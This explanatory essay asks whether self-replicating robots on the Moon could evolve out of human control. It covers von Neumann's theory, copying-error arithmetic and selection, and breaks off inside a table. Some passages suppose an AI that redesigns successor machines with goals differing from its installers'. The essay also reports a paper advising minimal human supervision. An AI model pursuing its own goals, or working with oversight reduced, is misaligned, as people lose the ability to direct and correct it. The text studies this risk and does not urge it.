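# Self-replicating robots on the Moon: whether machines that build and improve machines would escape control

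## The argument about robots building robots on the Moon

A self-replicating machine makes a working copy of itself, which can in turn make copies. Nobody has built one that makes its copies from raw materials. Engineers have proposed one for the Moon for more than forty years, because the Moon has metals, silicon, oxygen and sunlight, while equipment from Earth has to come by rocket. A modest shipment of machines that could dig, refine and build more of themselves might grow into an industry far larger than anyone could afford to launch. *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), a NASA conference paper, proposed an automated, remotely controlled lunar factory that would build duplicates of itself, each able to replicate again. In August 2026 Elon Musk told investors that SpaceX intends to build satellite factories on the Moon, as Kovac (2026) reported in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build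 satellite factories on the moon*, although a factory that builds satellites does not necessarily copy itself.

Living things also copy themselves, though imperfectly. Some of the imperfections pass to the next generation, and given enough time the descendants look and behave quite unlike their ancestors. If lunar machines changed in the same way, their makers might be unable to control them.

### Four steps, and who holds them

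Laid out in order, the argument runs:

1. Robots on the Moon build more robots, with little or nothing from Earth.
2. The copies differ slightly from their parents, and their own offspring inherit the differences.
3. The differences accumulate, either because some variants copy themselves faster or survive better than others, or because a designer (a person, or an AI that runs the machines) deliberately improves each generation.
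4. The makers can no longer direct the result.

A camp of machines on the Moon might consist of digging robots, a furnace and a workshop. The workshop builds everything in the camp from one stored file, and when it has enough parts it sets up a daughter camp with its own copy of the file. During one copying, a single bit flips and changes the height of the cleats on the diggers' wheels from 20 millimetres to 22. The diggers in the new camp slip a little less on slopes and bring in soil a little faster, so their camp founds its own daughter camps a little sooner. After many generations, most diggers on the Moon have 22-millimetre cleats. No engineer chose this change, though probably none would object to it. The worry is that thousands of such changes could accumulate, some of them in parts that matter more than wheels.

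The four-step form of the argument is a reconstruction from several works. *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, by Alex Ellery and A. E. Eiben, comes closest to containing all four steps. Ellery is a space engineer at Carleton University in Canada who has been developing a self-replicating machine for the Moon, and Eiben is a computer scientist in Amsterdam who works on robot evolution. They want the machine to build itself almost entirely from lunar material. They hold that any self-replicator that copies genetic information is subject to Darwinian evolution, and that variation across generations "implies a degree of uncontrollability". They propose several layers of safeguards and do not conclude that nobody should build the machine. The link from variation to lost control is the part of the argument that most needs support, but they give it a single sentence and offer no model or experiment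 for it.

Ellery and Eiben worry about chance errors and machines that learn on the job, but they say little about machines that deliberately design better successors. Taylor and Dorin cover that half of the third step better in *The Next Evolution*, a chapter of their history of self-replicating machines. The chapter discusses such machines in general, not only lunar ones. They point out that a parent machine might intentionally design an improved offspring instead of relying on a lucky mutation, and they connect this with the fear that a line of ever more intelligent machines would pursue goals other than ours. They also report that they knew of no serious scientific investigation of self-designing machines.

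Advocates of lunar industry tend to accept the first step and an optimistic version of the third. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 480*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, summarises a 2016 paper by NASA researchers who propose to land equipment too simple to replicate itself and "evolve it toward the self-replication capability". By "evolve" they mean that each generation of machinery makes more of what the next one needs, much as industry on Earth advanced from the 1700s to the present. In summarising the paper, Clark does not suggest that the machines might escape human control during this process.

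### Butler, Marshall and Eliot

The general argument is about a century older than spaceflight engineering. In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand, wrote to a Christchurch newspaper that people were creating their own successors and should destroy all machines. Taylor and Dorin's *Babbage Meets Darwin* traces how Butler developed the idea up to his novel *Erewhon* (1872). The novel partly concedes the obvious objection that no machine gives birth to another, saying that machines have only "the germ of a true reproductive system". But it adds that machines had only recently acquired the beginnings of a mouth and stomach, so their reproduction might advance in the same way. It also argues that machines already reproduce as a group, since other machines make nearly all of them, and that people improve them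 because they profit from it. The economist Alfred Marshall described selection among accidental variations much more clearly in a talk in Cambridge around 1867. He imagined a machine that makes others like itself, whose descendants vary slightly by accident, and among which those best at supplying themselves with fuel last longest. The talk was not published until 1994.

George Eliot took up the subject in *Shadows of the Coming Race* (1879), an essay in the form of a quarrel between a gloomy narrator and an optimistic friend, Trost. Trost argues that machines need people to build, feed and read them: "When we cease, they cease." The narrator answers that a machine might one day find and take in the material to replace what it wears out, and then reproduce by splitting or budding. Machines could reach that stage "either by man's contrivance or as an unforeseen result", and natural selection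 would then lead them to displace people. Butler thought that Eliot had copied *Erewhon*, but Taylor and Dorin consider it quite possible that she reached the idea independently, since she knew Darwin and followed the science of the day. Neither Butler nor Eliot had any evidence beyond analogy, and Eliot's narrator admits at the end that nobody really holds these views. Trost's objection is still relevant, because anyone who wants machines to replicate on the Moon must first settle whether they can do without people.

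### Copies, blueprints and closure

The first step of the argument concerns self-replication, and the second concerns self-reproduction. Self-replication means making a working copy that can itself make copies. Self-reproduction is self-replication in which the offspring may differ from the parent and pass the differences on. Ellery and Eiben mention this distinction but then use "self-replication" for both. This is common in the field and causes confusion, because a system that replicates exactly can multiply but cannot evolve. Taylor and Dorin call a self-replicating machine a "maker-replicator" if people want it for the other things it can manufacture, and an "evo-replicator" if it can evolve. A lunar factory would be a maker-replicator. The argument is that it would also become an evo-replicator, whether or not anyone wanted it to. Many of the people who work on maker-replicators try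 hard to keep them from evolving.

A machine passes on a difference only if the difference is in its blueprint, the stored description that the workshop builds from and copies into the offspring. In living things, biologists call the counterpart of the blueprint the genotype and the resulting body the phenotype. Suppose a worn cutting tool leaves one batch of wheels with cleats two millimetres too tall. Those diggers grip better, but their file still specifies 20 millimetres, so the tall cleats disappear once the tool is replaced. If a flipped bit in the file changed the height to 22 millimetres, every descendant would inherit the taller cleats. Ellery makes the general point in *Engineering a lunar photolithoautotroph on the moon* that the genotype stores the information, while selection operates on the phenotype. Here, how well the wheel works in the soil determines whether the file spreads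 or dies out.

Machines need not follow the rules of biological inheritance. Taylor and Dorin suggest that a parent machine could copy the state of its control system, including what it had learned over its working life, directly into its offspring. A digger that had learned to take slopes at an angle would then pass on that habit as well as its physical design. Anyone who wanted to prevent inherited change would have to monitor the learned software as well as the construction file.

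Ellery, in *Are self replicating machines feasible*, defines a universal constructor as a machine that can fabricate any physical product, given instructions, suitable raw materials and energy in an appropriate form. That includes a copy of itself. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of such a machine in the 1940s. The requirements for materials and energy matter a lot on the Moon, where the materials are in the ground and most of the surface has no sunlight for two weeks of every month.

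The thing that replicates also doesn't have to be a single robot. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) distinguish a machine that copies itself from a factory of specialised machines, none of which can replicate alone but which together can make every machine in the factory. The camp in the example is a factory of this kind, since its diggers cannot build diggers. A better wheel spreads only if it helps the whole camp found daughter camps sooner, so a small improvement in one part may make little difference if a slow furnace is holding the camp back. Because the camp replicates as a whole, selection would also act on far fewer parents than it does among bacteria, and those parents would reproduce more slowly.

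How well such a camp could manage without Earth depends on its closure, the share of what it needs to copy itself (materials, parts, energy and information) that it supplies itself. Taylor and Dorin distinguish two kinds of physical closure. A system has production closure if it can make all its components, and material closure if it can gather all its raw materials from its surroundings. A camp might have all the iron and glass it needs but be unable to make the chip that controls a wheel motor, or it might be able to make every part but lack one element. Taylor and Dorin call a physical maker-replicator with full material closure a distant dream, and regard production closure as unsolved for physical machines in general.

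In 1967, the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse described every self-replicating system as having a *Rahmen*, or frame, made up of all the outside facilities it relies on. The simpler the frame a system can manage with, the more autonomous it is (Taylor and Dorin, *More Recent Developments*). The difference between needing little from Earth and needing nothing therefore matters a great deal to the lunar argument, because a camp that makes 99 per cent of its own mass but imports its chips will stop growing if the chip supply ends.

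### Two routes of change

The third step covers two very different processes with the same outcome. In the first, machines make accidental copying errors, and selection acts on them. Some errors must leave a machine able to work and replicate, and some of those must be improvements. Ellery and Eiben note that most mutations do harm, and that engineers might build a replicator so brittle that every mutation breaks it. Such a machine would copy itself but never evolve. Where selection does operate, it favours whatever leads to more copies, which may not be what the makers wanted. For example, a camp that uses metal for its own growth when it is supposed to export it will found daughter camps faster than neighbours that export theirs.

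In deliberate redesign, a designer looks at how the wheels perform, tests alternatives in simulation, and writes a new wheel into the next blueprint. The wheels, suspension and steering software can all change in one generation, including in combinations that chance could hardly reach because the intermediate versions would not drive. The designer might be an engineer on Earth using teleoperation (controlling a robot remotely) or an AI on the Moon. In a 1991 paper that Taylor and Dorin discuss, J. Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin considered artificial life forms that would speed up their own evolution by modifying their own genetic material.

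Real projects often mix chance variation with human choice. Ellery and Eiben cite unpublished work from 2010 in which Setterfield and Ellery used an evolutionary algorithm to design the chassis of a planetary rover. The program randomly varied the number of wheels, their radius and width, the size of the cleats and the weight of the vehicle. It scored each version on a measure people had chosen, the drawbar pull predicted by a mathematical model of wheels on soil. Drawbar pull is the pulling force a vehicle has left after moving itself. This example belongs with deliberate redesign, since the algorithm was a design tool and no rover copied anything.

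The Autonomous Robot Evolution team aims to have robots selected away from Earth, based partly on how they perform on the planet where they are built. Alan Winfield told Digital Trends that the plan is to land robot fabricators, test the robots they produce in the real environment, and see quickly which ones succeed. There is also a practical reason to let machines evolve. Taylor and Dorin judge that no designer could foresee every situation a machine will meet in the real world, and that decades of robotics favour machines that learn or evolve. Even the engineers who most want a lunar factory to stay as they designed it may therefore have to let it adapt to keep it working.

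The two routes call for different precautions. Error-correcting codes, which add redundant data to a file so that the receiver can detect and repair damage, would have caught the flipped bit that lengthened the cleats. They would not stop an AI from deliberately redesigning a wheel, because the workshop would be copying the new blueprint perfectly.

### Three ways to lose control

"The makers can no longer direct the result" could mean at least three things. Ellery and Eiben name two dangers of runaway replication: uncontrolled growth in numbers and unwanted changes in the form and function of individual machines. A third possibility, from the literature on AI and artificial life, is that people can no longer set the machines' goals.

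Growth in numbers does not require evolution. Identical diggers could strip a region of the Moon if nobody could halt the workshops, so the argument for this danger needs only its first step. The diggers' form and behaviour would become unpredictable only if changes were inherited. Engineers might rely on the steep walls of a pit to keep the diggers in, and find after some generations that the cleats have grown tall enough for the diggers to climb out. The engineers might still be able to switch everything off, just as a horse breeder who cannot predict each foal still decides how many mares to breed.

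Loss of control over goals is the hardest kind to define. A digger with a fixed control program has goals only in the sense that it does some things reliably. On the blind route, "losing" them would mean that lineages which ignored the export schedule had outgrown those which kept to it. Taylor and Dorin think that open-ended evolution, which keeps producing novelty as life on Earth has done, could give rise to machines that act on their own goals, and they note that some researchers hope for this in virtual worlds. *More Recent Developments* also reports that no artificial evolutionary system has come near open-ended evolution, and that such systems settle down after an initial burst. Deliberate redesign could lead to different goals more directly, because an AI that designs the next generation may already have aims that differ from those of the people who installed it. Writers on the subject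 easily confuse the three kinds of lost control, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

"Threshold" can also mislead, because it has three meanings here. The first concerns closure, the share of its own needs that a system supplies. Above a certain share, a lunar system could keep growing after shipments from Earth had stopped. The second concerns the error rate, and passing it works against the argument, because with too many copying errors selection can no longer preserve a working blueprint and the machines degenerate. The third concerns complexity. Von Neumann argued that below a certain number of parts a machine can build only machines simpler than itself, while above it a machine can build others as complex or more so. A camp below this threshold would build worse diggers each time until it could build none.

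## Theory: how a machine can build a machine as complex as itself

Living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over the history of life their descendants have become far more elaborate. Most tools, however, are more complicated than the things people make with them. A lathe, for example, is more complicated than the bolts it makes. If machines built machines, each generation might be a little simpler than the one before. Von Neumann gave a reason to expect this in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which the philosopher Arthur Burks later edited for *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). A machine that makes another has to contain a complete description of it, plus rules for doing the work, so it should always be more complicated than the machine it makes. Von Neumann noted that this view and the opposite one, suggested by living things, can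 each seem obvious, although they contradict each other.

He doubted that biology could settle the matter, because nobody yet understood organisms well enough. He reasoned instead about imaginary machines whose parts he could define completely. These machines float in a large container with an unlimited supply of loose parts, of only a dozen or so kinds, which they pick up and join together. In talks to a small group of friends in 1948, he described eight kinds: four that produce, combine or block signals, a rigid girder, a welding tool, a cutting tool, and a "muscle" that contracts. When a part bumps into a machine, the machine can identify it by testing how it responds. A girder does not pass on a signal, for example, and a muscle shortens when stimulated.

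### One blueprint, used twice

Von Neumann's solution combines three machines. Any machine X has a blueprint, φ(X). The constructor, A, reads φ(X) and builds X from loose parts. The copier, B, duplicates any blueprint it receives without following the instructions in it. The controller, C, switches A and B on at the right moments, attaches the copied blueprint to the finished machine, and releases the pair.

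None of these can reproduce alone. If A receives φ(A), it builds another A, but the new A has no blueprint and can build nothing. B multiplies blueprints and never builds a machine. But X can be any machine at all, including the three of them joined together. With φ(A + B + C) attached, the combination A + B + C goes through this cycle:

1. C starts B, which copies the blueprint. There is now one machine with two blueprints.
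2. C starts A, which reads one blueprint and builds a second A + B + C, using up that blueprint as it goes. There are now two machines and one blueprint.
3. C attaches the remaining blueprint to the new machine and releases it.

The new machine is as complex as its parent and has everything it needs to repeat the cycle. Von Neumann avoided circular reasoning by specifying A, B and C to work for any X before substituting A + B + C for X.

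In this version, the parent ends up without a blueprint, so only one machine can reproduce at a time and each parent is left idle after building its offspring. Burks added a remedy in a note. If B makes three copies instead of two, parent and offspring each keep one, and the population can double. In the lunar camp, the workshop would serve as A, the computer that duplicates the construction file as B, and the scheduling software as C. The camp would keep its own blueprint anyway, because reading a digital file does not destroy it.

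A follows the instructions in the blueprint, while B copies the blueprint, and reproduction needs both. If the machine only followed the instructions, its offspring would have no blueprint. Including a description of the blueprint in the blueprint wouldn't solve this, because that description would need its own description, and so on forever. Copying the blueprint without interpreting it avoids this problem, as Taylor and Dorin explain in *From Idea to Reality*, another chapter of their history. Cells do much the same with DNA, which they translate into proteins and separately copy for the daughter cell. Von Neumann had the scheme by 1948, five years before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA.

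A machine could reproduce without a blueprint by examining itself and copying what it found. Von Neumann thought this would be harder to design, because a machine's parts connect in all directions and it is difficult to keep track of which ones it has already listed, whereas a blueprint is a single chain that is easy to copy from end to end. But *More Recent Developments* credits Richard Laing with showing in the 1970s that a simple automaton could reproduce by self-inspection, and that its offspring could inherit characteristics the parent had acquired. On the Moon, those characteristics would include wear and damage. If the workshop built new diggers by measuring its existing ones instead of reading the design file, one batch of wheel cleats made with a worn cutting tool could change the wheels of every later generation.

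It may also be that every reliable replicator needs a blueprint. *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) describes an argument for this from constructor theory, an approach to physics that frames laws in terms of which transformations are possible. If the laws of nature do not already contain designs for organisms, copying a complex organism directly cannot be accurate, and accurate reproduction requires a separate blueprint and a machine that reads it. The argument still allows crude copying, and direct copying of simple things. If it is right, any accurate lunar replicator would have a blueprint, and a change to that blueprint could become permanent. It is less clear what a blueprint contributes beyond accuracy. McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp, in *Who Needs Genomes?* (2001), thought that significant questions remained about the specific benefits of von Neumann's arrangement.

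### A fourth machine, and inherited change

Von Neumann then added a fourth machine, D, which can be anything the constructor can build. If a plain A + B + C receives φ(A + B + C + D), it builds an offspring that has a D. The offspring is more complicated than its parent, though somebody had to supply the longer blueprint. From then on, every generation makes a D along with a copy of itself. On the Moon, D might be a satellite part that the camp makes for export.

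Von Neumann defined a mutation as a random change to one element anywhere in the system. If the change damages A, B or C, the machine usually cannot complete the cycle. For instance, the controller might fail to start the copier. If the change falls in the part of the blueprint that describes A, B or C, the offspring is defective and sterile. But if it falls in the part that describes D, the offspring has a slightly different machine, D′, in place of D. It reproduces normally and passes D′ on. He expected most, but not all, random mutations to be lethal.

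The second step of the lunar argument, that copies differ and pass the differences on, therefore rests on the logic of the design, not on an analogy with animals. The third step does not follow, because the model includes no selection. Parts are unlimited in von Neumann's container, so machines with a D and machines with a D′ do not compete for them, and neither kind crowds out the other.

The boundary between D and the rest would also be less clear on the Moon. A lunar camp has to dig and refine its own materials, which von Neumann's machines do not, so its diggers and furnace belong to the machinery of reproduction and only its exports are clearly part of D. A serious error in a larger share of the blueprint would therefore stop the camp from reproducing. But real machines tolerate small changes. A digger with 22-millimetre cleats still digs, so that change could spread even though it lies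 outside D. A harmless change to an export could not spread in the same way, because it would not affect how fast the camp multiplied.

### How much of the threshold von Neumann proved

Von Neumann concluded that both views in the original puzzle are correct. Machines below his threshold of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves. Machines above it need not lose complexity this way, and construction "can become explosive" if someone arranges the process properly. He guessed that the threshold would be in the millions of parts for machines made from one or two dozen kinds of simple part, but he had no good estimate. The number also depends on what counts as a part. A camp that receives finished motors and chips from Earth has far fewer pieces to assemble than one that starts from ore.

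It is also unclear what has to exceed the threshold. Von Neumann called it "complication", meaning the ability to do difficult things, and used the number of parts only as a crude substitute. He said that these claims would stay vague until someone defined the concept properly. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, suggest measuring the threshold by the length of the shortest description of a self-reproducing machine. They also propose, by analogy, that an AI system can keep improving itself only if it can form and use a sufficiently complete description of itself. This hypothesis doesn't specify a numerical threshold, but it is relevant to deliberate redesign. To improve the lunar camp, an AI would need an accurate description of it, and the construction file would already provide much of one.

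Von Neumann set out to prove something more limited. In a manuscript from 1952 and 1953, he planned to show that one machine can construct another, that a single machine can construct every other, and that a machine can construct itself. He replaced the floating parts with a cellular automaton, an endless grid of square cells that change in step according to a fixed rule. Each cell is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its present state and those of its four neighbours. A machine in this world is a pattern of cells. Von Neumann put the manuscript aside before finishing the design, and Burks showed how to complete it. Taylor and Dorin put the size of one machine with its blueprint at about 200,000 cells and date the first computer implementation, which was somewhat simplified, to 1995.

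In the manuscript, von Neumann also asks whether machines that build machines can progress from simpler and less efficient types to more complicated and more efficient ones. He thought an answer would mean little without a more precise definition of "efficiency". His work therefore shows that machines need not build machines simpler than themselves and that offspring can inherit changes, but not that a line of such machines would become more capable if left alone.

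Yet von Neumann may have cared most about that growth in complexity. Barry McMullin, who studied artificial life at Dublin City University, argues that von Neumann's real problem was how machines could become more complex over the generations, and that copying was only a means to that. The lectures support this reading. In them, von Neumann approached self-reproduction through the worry about degeneration, and he excluded growing crystals, which copy themselves in an obvious sense, by requiring that true self-reproduction include inheritable mutations. Taylor and Dorin likewise conclude that he wanted machines complex enough to solve hard scientific and engineering problems, and saw reproduction and evolution as a way to get them.

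On McMullin's reading, the great advantage of A, B and C is that they can stay the same while everything else changes. The same three machines can carry a trivial D or a very complex one, and a long series of small changes to the blueprint could lead from one to the other, with every machine along the way still able to reproduce. The physicist Freeman Dyson made a similar point about the evolution of organisms: "You have only to modify and extend the genetic instructions." A universal constructor on the Moon could evolve this way to some extent, whether or not its designers wanted it to. But a population of machines would not necessarily follow such a path. Random errors would have to add useful instructions as well as alter existing ones, and the machines would have to keep working at each stage.

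The word "universal" can also mislead, because a constructor is universal only for some class of machines. If it does not belong to that class, it may be unable to copy itself. For example, a lunar workshop might make any part up to two metres long but have a three-metre crane.

### Copying without a general constructor

Much simpler things can copy themselves. In 1984 the computer scientist Christopher Langton designed a small loop of cells for a grid whose cells have eight states. A string of signals circulates inside the loop. At a junction the string splits into two copies, one of which keeps circulating while the other runs out along an arm. The signals make the arm grow and turn corners until it closes on itself, then circulate inside the new loop. The string serves both as instructions and as something to copy, like von Neumann's blueprint. *Self-replication and Computational Universality*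 (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) gives the size of Langton's loop as 86 cells and cites later loops of 12 cells and even five.

Langton's loops copy themselves, but copying alone does not cross the threshold if the threshold concerns what machines can do and whether that can grow, as von Neumann's definition of complication suggests. A loop can build only loops, because it has no general constructor that could read a different description and build a different machine. A changed signal is therefore far more likely to produce a broken loop than a new kind of device, and a loop's offspring can equal it but have no obvious way to surpass it. If complication is measured by the number of parts instead, the loops do look like counterexamples to the threshold, since a tiny machine makes another exactly as complicated as itself.

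Adding mutation is not enough either. Before Nils Aall Barricelli became the first person to run evolution experiments on a computer, in 1953, he ran simulations on graph paper in which whole numbers copied themselves along a strip of squares. When copies of two numbers fell in the same square, a different number appeared there and then copied itself. The numbers reproduced and passed on mutations, but Barricelli complained that they "will never become anything more complex than plain numbers", as Taylor and Dorin recount.

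Researchers often call reproduction trivial if the rules of the surrounding world do most of the copying. Taylor's *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability* (1999) argues that the number of different variants a system can pass on is what matters for evolution. A crystal can pass on a few at most, while a system with a general blueprint can pass on indefinitely many.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* suggests that designers of molecular machines could give up universality, so that the machines could still replicate but not evolve. A lunar workshop that could make only the parts of a lunar camp would follow the same principle. It would also be less useful, because much of the appeal of a lunar factory is that it could make other things.

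### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

Von Neumann built an example of self-reproduction without defining it precisely, and mathematicians have since proposed several definitions. Cotler and colleagues use a minimal definition, which requires a bounded pattern to change over time and produce any number of copies that go through the same changes. They used it to test the hypothesis that any world where a general-purpose computer can be built also allows machines to replicate. The hypothesis is tempting because such a computer can run a quine, a program that prints its own text.

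A system that can carry out any computation cannot necessarily support self-replication. Cotler and colleagues showed this by constructing a one-dimensional cellular automaton in which small computing heads move along a tape. Each head can carry out any computation, but it halts if it comes close to another head or reaches a cell that another head has marked. Because the heads cannot exchange information, they cannot cooperate to make new heads, and no pattern meets the definition of self-replication. A quine, a program that prints its own code, copies the description of a copier without making another copier. Similarly, a computer on the Moon that produced a flawless design for a new camp would still need a workshop to build it. Cotler and colleagues also proved that a cellular automaton with the stronger ability to simulate every other one of the same dimension does support self-replicating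 machines.

Their minimal definition does not say who does the copying. In one well-known cellular automaton, the rule of the grid copies every pattern, so even a random scatter of cells multiplies. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, wants to exclude such cases, and does so by asking what happens when an experimenter interferes. An object reproduces itself if it meets four conditions:

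- It produces ever more copies.
- It consists of a code and a machine, such that the offspring inherit changes to the code but not changes to the machine.
- The code contains enough information to work out the machine.
- The code stops multiplying if the experimenter removes the machine.

Doubrovinski proved that this definition excludes the grid that copies everything. It also excludes a trivial "infection", in which cells switch on their neighbours. The claim that it includes von Neumann's own machine is still a conjecture.

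Doubrovinski also showed that, in an abstract model of reproduction, observation alone cannot reveal whether a machine's parent built it from a description or its surroundings copied it directly. Finding out requires interfering with the process. Engineers might have a similar difficulty with a replicating camp. If each new camp had the same cleats and driving habits as its parent, they could not tell by watching which of these came from the file. They would have to change something in one camp and see whether the change appeared in the next. A limited trial also could not establish that a camp would keep reproducing, since a machine may make several good copies and then fail.

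Mathematicians have had less success in connecting replication with the growth of novelty. *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram* (2026) reports a search for self-replication across 262,144 cellular automaton rules and compares the results with existing scores for how open-ended each rule's behaviour is. The correlation was −0.002, practically zero. The scores come from an AI model that rates the visual novelty of the patterns, so they are a poor measure of evolution. Still, the result does not support the idea that a world where things copy themselves will also tend to keep producing new things.

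### Parts, energy and damage

All of these machines exist in worlds much simpler than the Moon. Von Neumann admitted that by assuming ready-made parts he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", and possibly the more important half. He also warned that the problem disappears if a theorist chooses parts that are too large. A robot could make another robot by clicking two finished halves together, but this would show little about how to make one from soil. A lunar camp would have to dig up material, separate the metals and shape them before its constructor could start. The logic of A, B and C does not determine how much of this the camp could do without help from Earth, which is the question of closure.

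Von Neumann left fuel and energy out of his first design, and thought he might later add a battery as one more kind of part. Taylor and Dorin point out that his machine also has no means of maintaining itself, so damage from outside could easily disable it. A lunar workshop would need power storage to last through two weeks without sunlight, and repair equipment to cope with abrasive dust. The blueprint would have to describe this equipment, and the workshop would have to be able to build it. Each addition would make the smallest possible replicator larger.

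The grids also follow their rules perfectly, so no copy goes wrong unless somebody changes it. Von Neumann intended to study a version in which parts behave with some randomness, but he never developed it. Cotler and colleagues list environmental noise as something future work must include. The theory shows what happens after an error, but it does not establish how often errors occur or how many a line of machines could survive.

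Von Neumann discussed faults in machines that are already running. The computers of his day stopped at the first error so that an engineer could find it. He said in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* that an organism built on that principle "would not run for a millisecond". Living things work around their faults and keep running, and a machine on the Moon with no engineer nearby would have to do the same. He suspected that this requires parts with considerable autonomy, several of which can take control in an emergency, and that these parts may then work against each other. He offered no model of how this would happen. If he was right, people could have trouble controlling a single robust machine even before it made any copies.

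## Theory: growth, copying errors and selection in numbers

Von Neumann's scheme lets machines multiply and inherit changes, but it doesn't specify any rates. Whether lunar machines would escape their makers' control depends on how quickly they multiply, how often a computer miscopies their blueprint, and how much faster a changed machine replicates. A few short, reliable formulas connect these quantities, but nobody has measured their values for lunar machines.

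### Growth and its limits

If every machine survives and makes r offspring in every generation, one machine becomes 1 + r machines after one generation and (1 + r)ᵐ after m generations. For Ellery's lunar machine, *Are self replicating machines feasible* uses r = 2 and m = 13. The population triples 13 times and reaches 3¹³, or 1,594,323.

Ellery and Eiben give about 2 million for the same case. Their formula adds up (1 + r)ⁱ for generations i = 1 to 13, which comes to 2,391,483. But (1 + r)ⁱ is the whole population at generation i, so the sum counts machines from earlier generations more than once. Apart from omitting the founder, the sum would be correct if each machine made three copies once and then stopped. The two figures differ by less than one generation's growth, so the argument does not depend on which is right.

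This growth is the main attraction of the idea. *Are self replicating machines feasible* assumes that landing a kilogram on the Moon costs $2 million, so a one-tonne seed factory would cost $2 billion to deliver. Spread over a million copies, that cost falls to $2 per kilogram, and the machines would reach that number in under 13 generations. The paper also advises keeping human supervision to a minimum, because the population would soon be too large for people to manage.

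The growth formula has no upper limit. If each machine weighed a tonne, the population would outweigh the Moon by the 42nd generation. Real growth must slow, and ecologists describe this with a carrying capacity, K, the largest population that the surroundings can support. In the simplest model, growth per individual falls steadily as the population rises and reaches zero at K.

Self-replicating robots on the Moon might first run short of a small part, such as circuit boards. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (Jensen, 2023) simulates a 12-year project in which four robots become 3,000 and turn an asteroid into the frame of a space station. The robots make their own legs and covers from asteroid material, but every new robot needs circuit boards from Earth, so the supply of boards limits their number.

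Energy is another limit. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a self-replicating interstellar probe that Freitas designed in 1979 and 1980, with a 443-ton seed factory that would draw 412 megawatts. A million such factories would use about 20 times as much power as humanity does now. Transport slows growth too. Ellery and Eiben note that central supply hubs would become bottlenecks as the machines multiplied. Once the camps in the middle of a settled region had used up their ground, only those at the edge would have fresh soil to dig. The settled area would then grow roughly with the square of time, which is much slower than doubling at regular intervals.

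If a fraction d of the machines also broke down in each generation, the growth factor would be (1 + r)(1 − d). With r = 2, the population would keep growing as long as fewer than two-thirds of the machines failed in each generation. Failures alone are therefore unlikely to stop a replicator that works reasonably well.

### How many copies are perfect

Suppose a blueprint has L bits, and the copier gets each bit wrong with probability R. It copies one bit correctly with probability 1 − R, and all L bits with probability (1 − R)ᴸ. For small R, this is very close to e⁻ᴿᴸ, where e is about 2.718 and RL is the average number of errors per copy.

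A blueprint of a billion bits takes up 125 megabytes. At an error rate of R = 10⁻⁹ per bit, which Ellery and Eiben say space systems routinely achieve, each copy has one error on average, and about 37 per cent of copies are perfect. At R = 10⁻¹⁵, which they say is desirable for a replicator, only about one copy in a million has an error. Error-correcting codes can reduce the rate this far, but they require extra memory.

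At an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵, copying all 1.6 million blueprints over 13 generations would introduce one or two errors in total. At 10⁻⁹, only about 1,300 of the final 1.6 million machines would still have the founder's exact blueprint, if flawed machines replicated as fast as perfect ones.

However, a flawed copy may still work. Ellery and Eiben put the error rate in copying human DNA at about 10⁻⁸ per letter, or about 30 errors per copy of some three billion letters, so almost no copy is perfect. People survive because most of these errors do little or no harm. A lunar blueprint would probably also contain some bits that hardly matter, such as those for the height of a wheel cleat, and others where an error would stop the furnace from working. To calculate how many copies work, we should set L to the number of bits that matter. Nobody knows that number for a lunar camp, since nobody has written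 the blueprint.

### The error threshold

Selection can remove flawed blueprints only if they breed more slowly than the intact one. Suppose a machine with the intact blueprint makes s offspring for every one that a flawed machine makes. Only a fraction e⁻ᴿᴸ of those s offspring inherit the blueprint intact. For every new machine that a flawed parent makes, an intact parent therefore makes s × e⁻ᴿᴸ new intact ones. The intact blueprint keeps its place in the population only if

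s × e⁻ᴿᴸ > 1, or equivalently RL < ln s.

This is the error threshold, which the German chemist Manfred Eigen worked out in the early 1970s for the molecules that preceded life. The derivation ignores the rare errors that repair earlier ones. Because the limit depends on the logarithm of s, even a large advantage allows only a few errors per copy. If the intact machine copied itself ten times as fast as its flawed relatives, it could tolerate an average of up to 2.3 errors per copy. If it were a hundred times as fast, the limit would be only 4.6.

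For the billion-bit blueprint with R = 10⁻⁹, the intact version must replicate more than 2.7 times as fast as the flawed ones. With R = 10⁻¹⁵, an advantage of just over one part in a million is enough. Ellery and Eiben give 10⁻⁶ as a typical error rate for spacecraft communications. That rate would put a thousand errors in each copy, too many for any realistic advantage to offset.

While there is room to grow, a population beyond the threshold may still contain some intact machines, as in the example where 1,300 were left. Their share keeps shrinking, and once the population stops growing they disappear as old machines wear out. A high error rate also produces many variants, but any improvements are lost in the same way. If a lucky error produced a better digger, further errors would spoil its blueprint faster than the digger's descendants could multiply.

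If every error were fatal, flawed machines would never copy themselves and the intact blueprint would have no competitors, but it could still die out. Suppose each machine made two copies and then wore out, and 37 per cent of copies were intact. Each machine would leave 0.74 working copies on average, and the population would shrink to zero.

Machines could thus evolve out of control through copying errors and selection only if the error rate were high enough to supply useful changes and low enough for selection to preserve them. Organisms stay within that range because lineages that left it died out. Engineers could give a lunar replicator an initial error rate far below it.

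### How long a better variant takes to spread

Suppose there are a million machines whose numbers normally double every year, and a copying error gives one of them a doubling time of 0.9 years. The variant's descendants double 1.11 times a year, so they gain 0.11 doublings a year on the rest. They need to gain about 20 doublings to equal the rest in number, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million, and that takes about 179 years. If the variant's doubling time were 0.5 years, its descendants would gain a full doubling every year and reach equal numbers in about 20 years.

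Taller wheel cleats would probably help much less than that. The table shows, for three kinds of replicator, how long a variant that starts as one in a million takes to become as common as the original. Freitas's probe has a doubling time of 53.7 years, and fast-growing bacteria double in about 20 minutes.

| How much the variant shortens the doubling time | Bacteria (20 minutes) | Lunar machines (1 year) | Freitas's probe (53.7 years) |
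|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 27 days | 1,970 years | 106,000 years |
| 10 per cent | 2.5 days | 179 years | 9,600 years |
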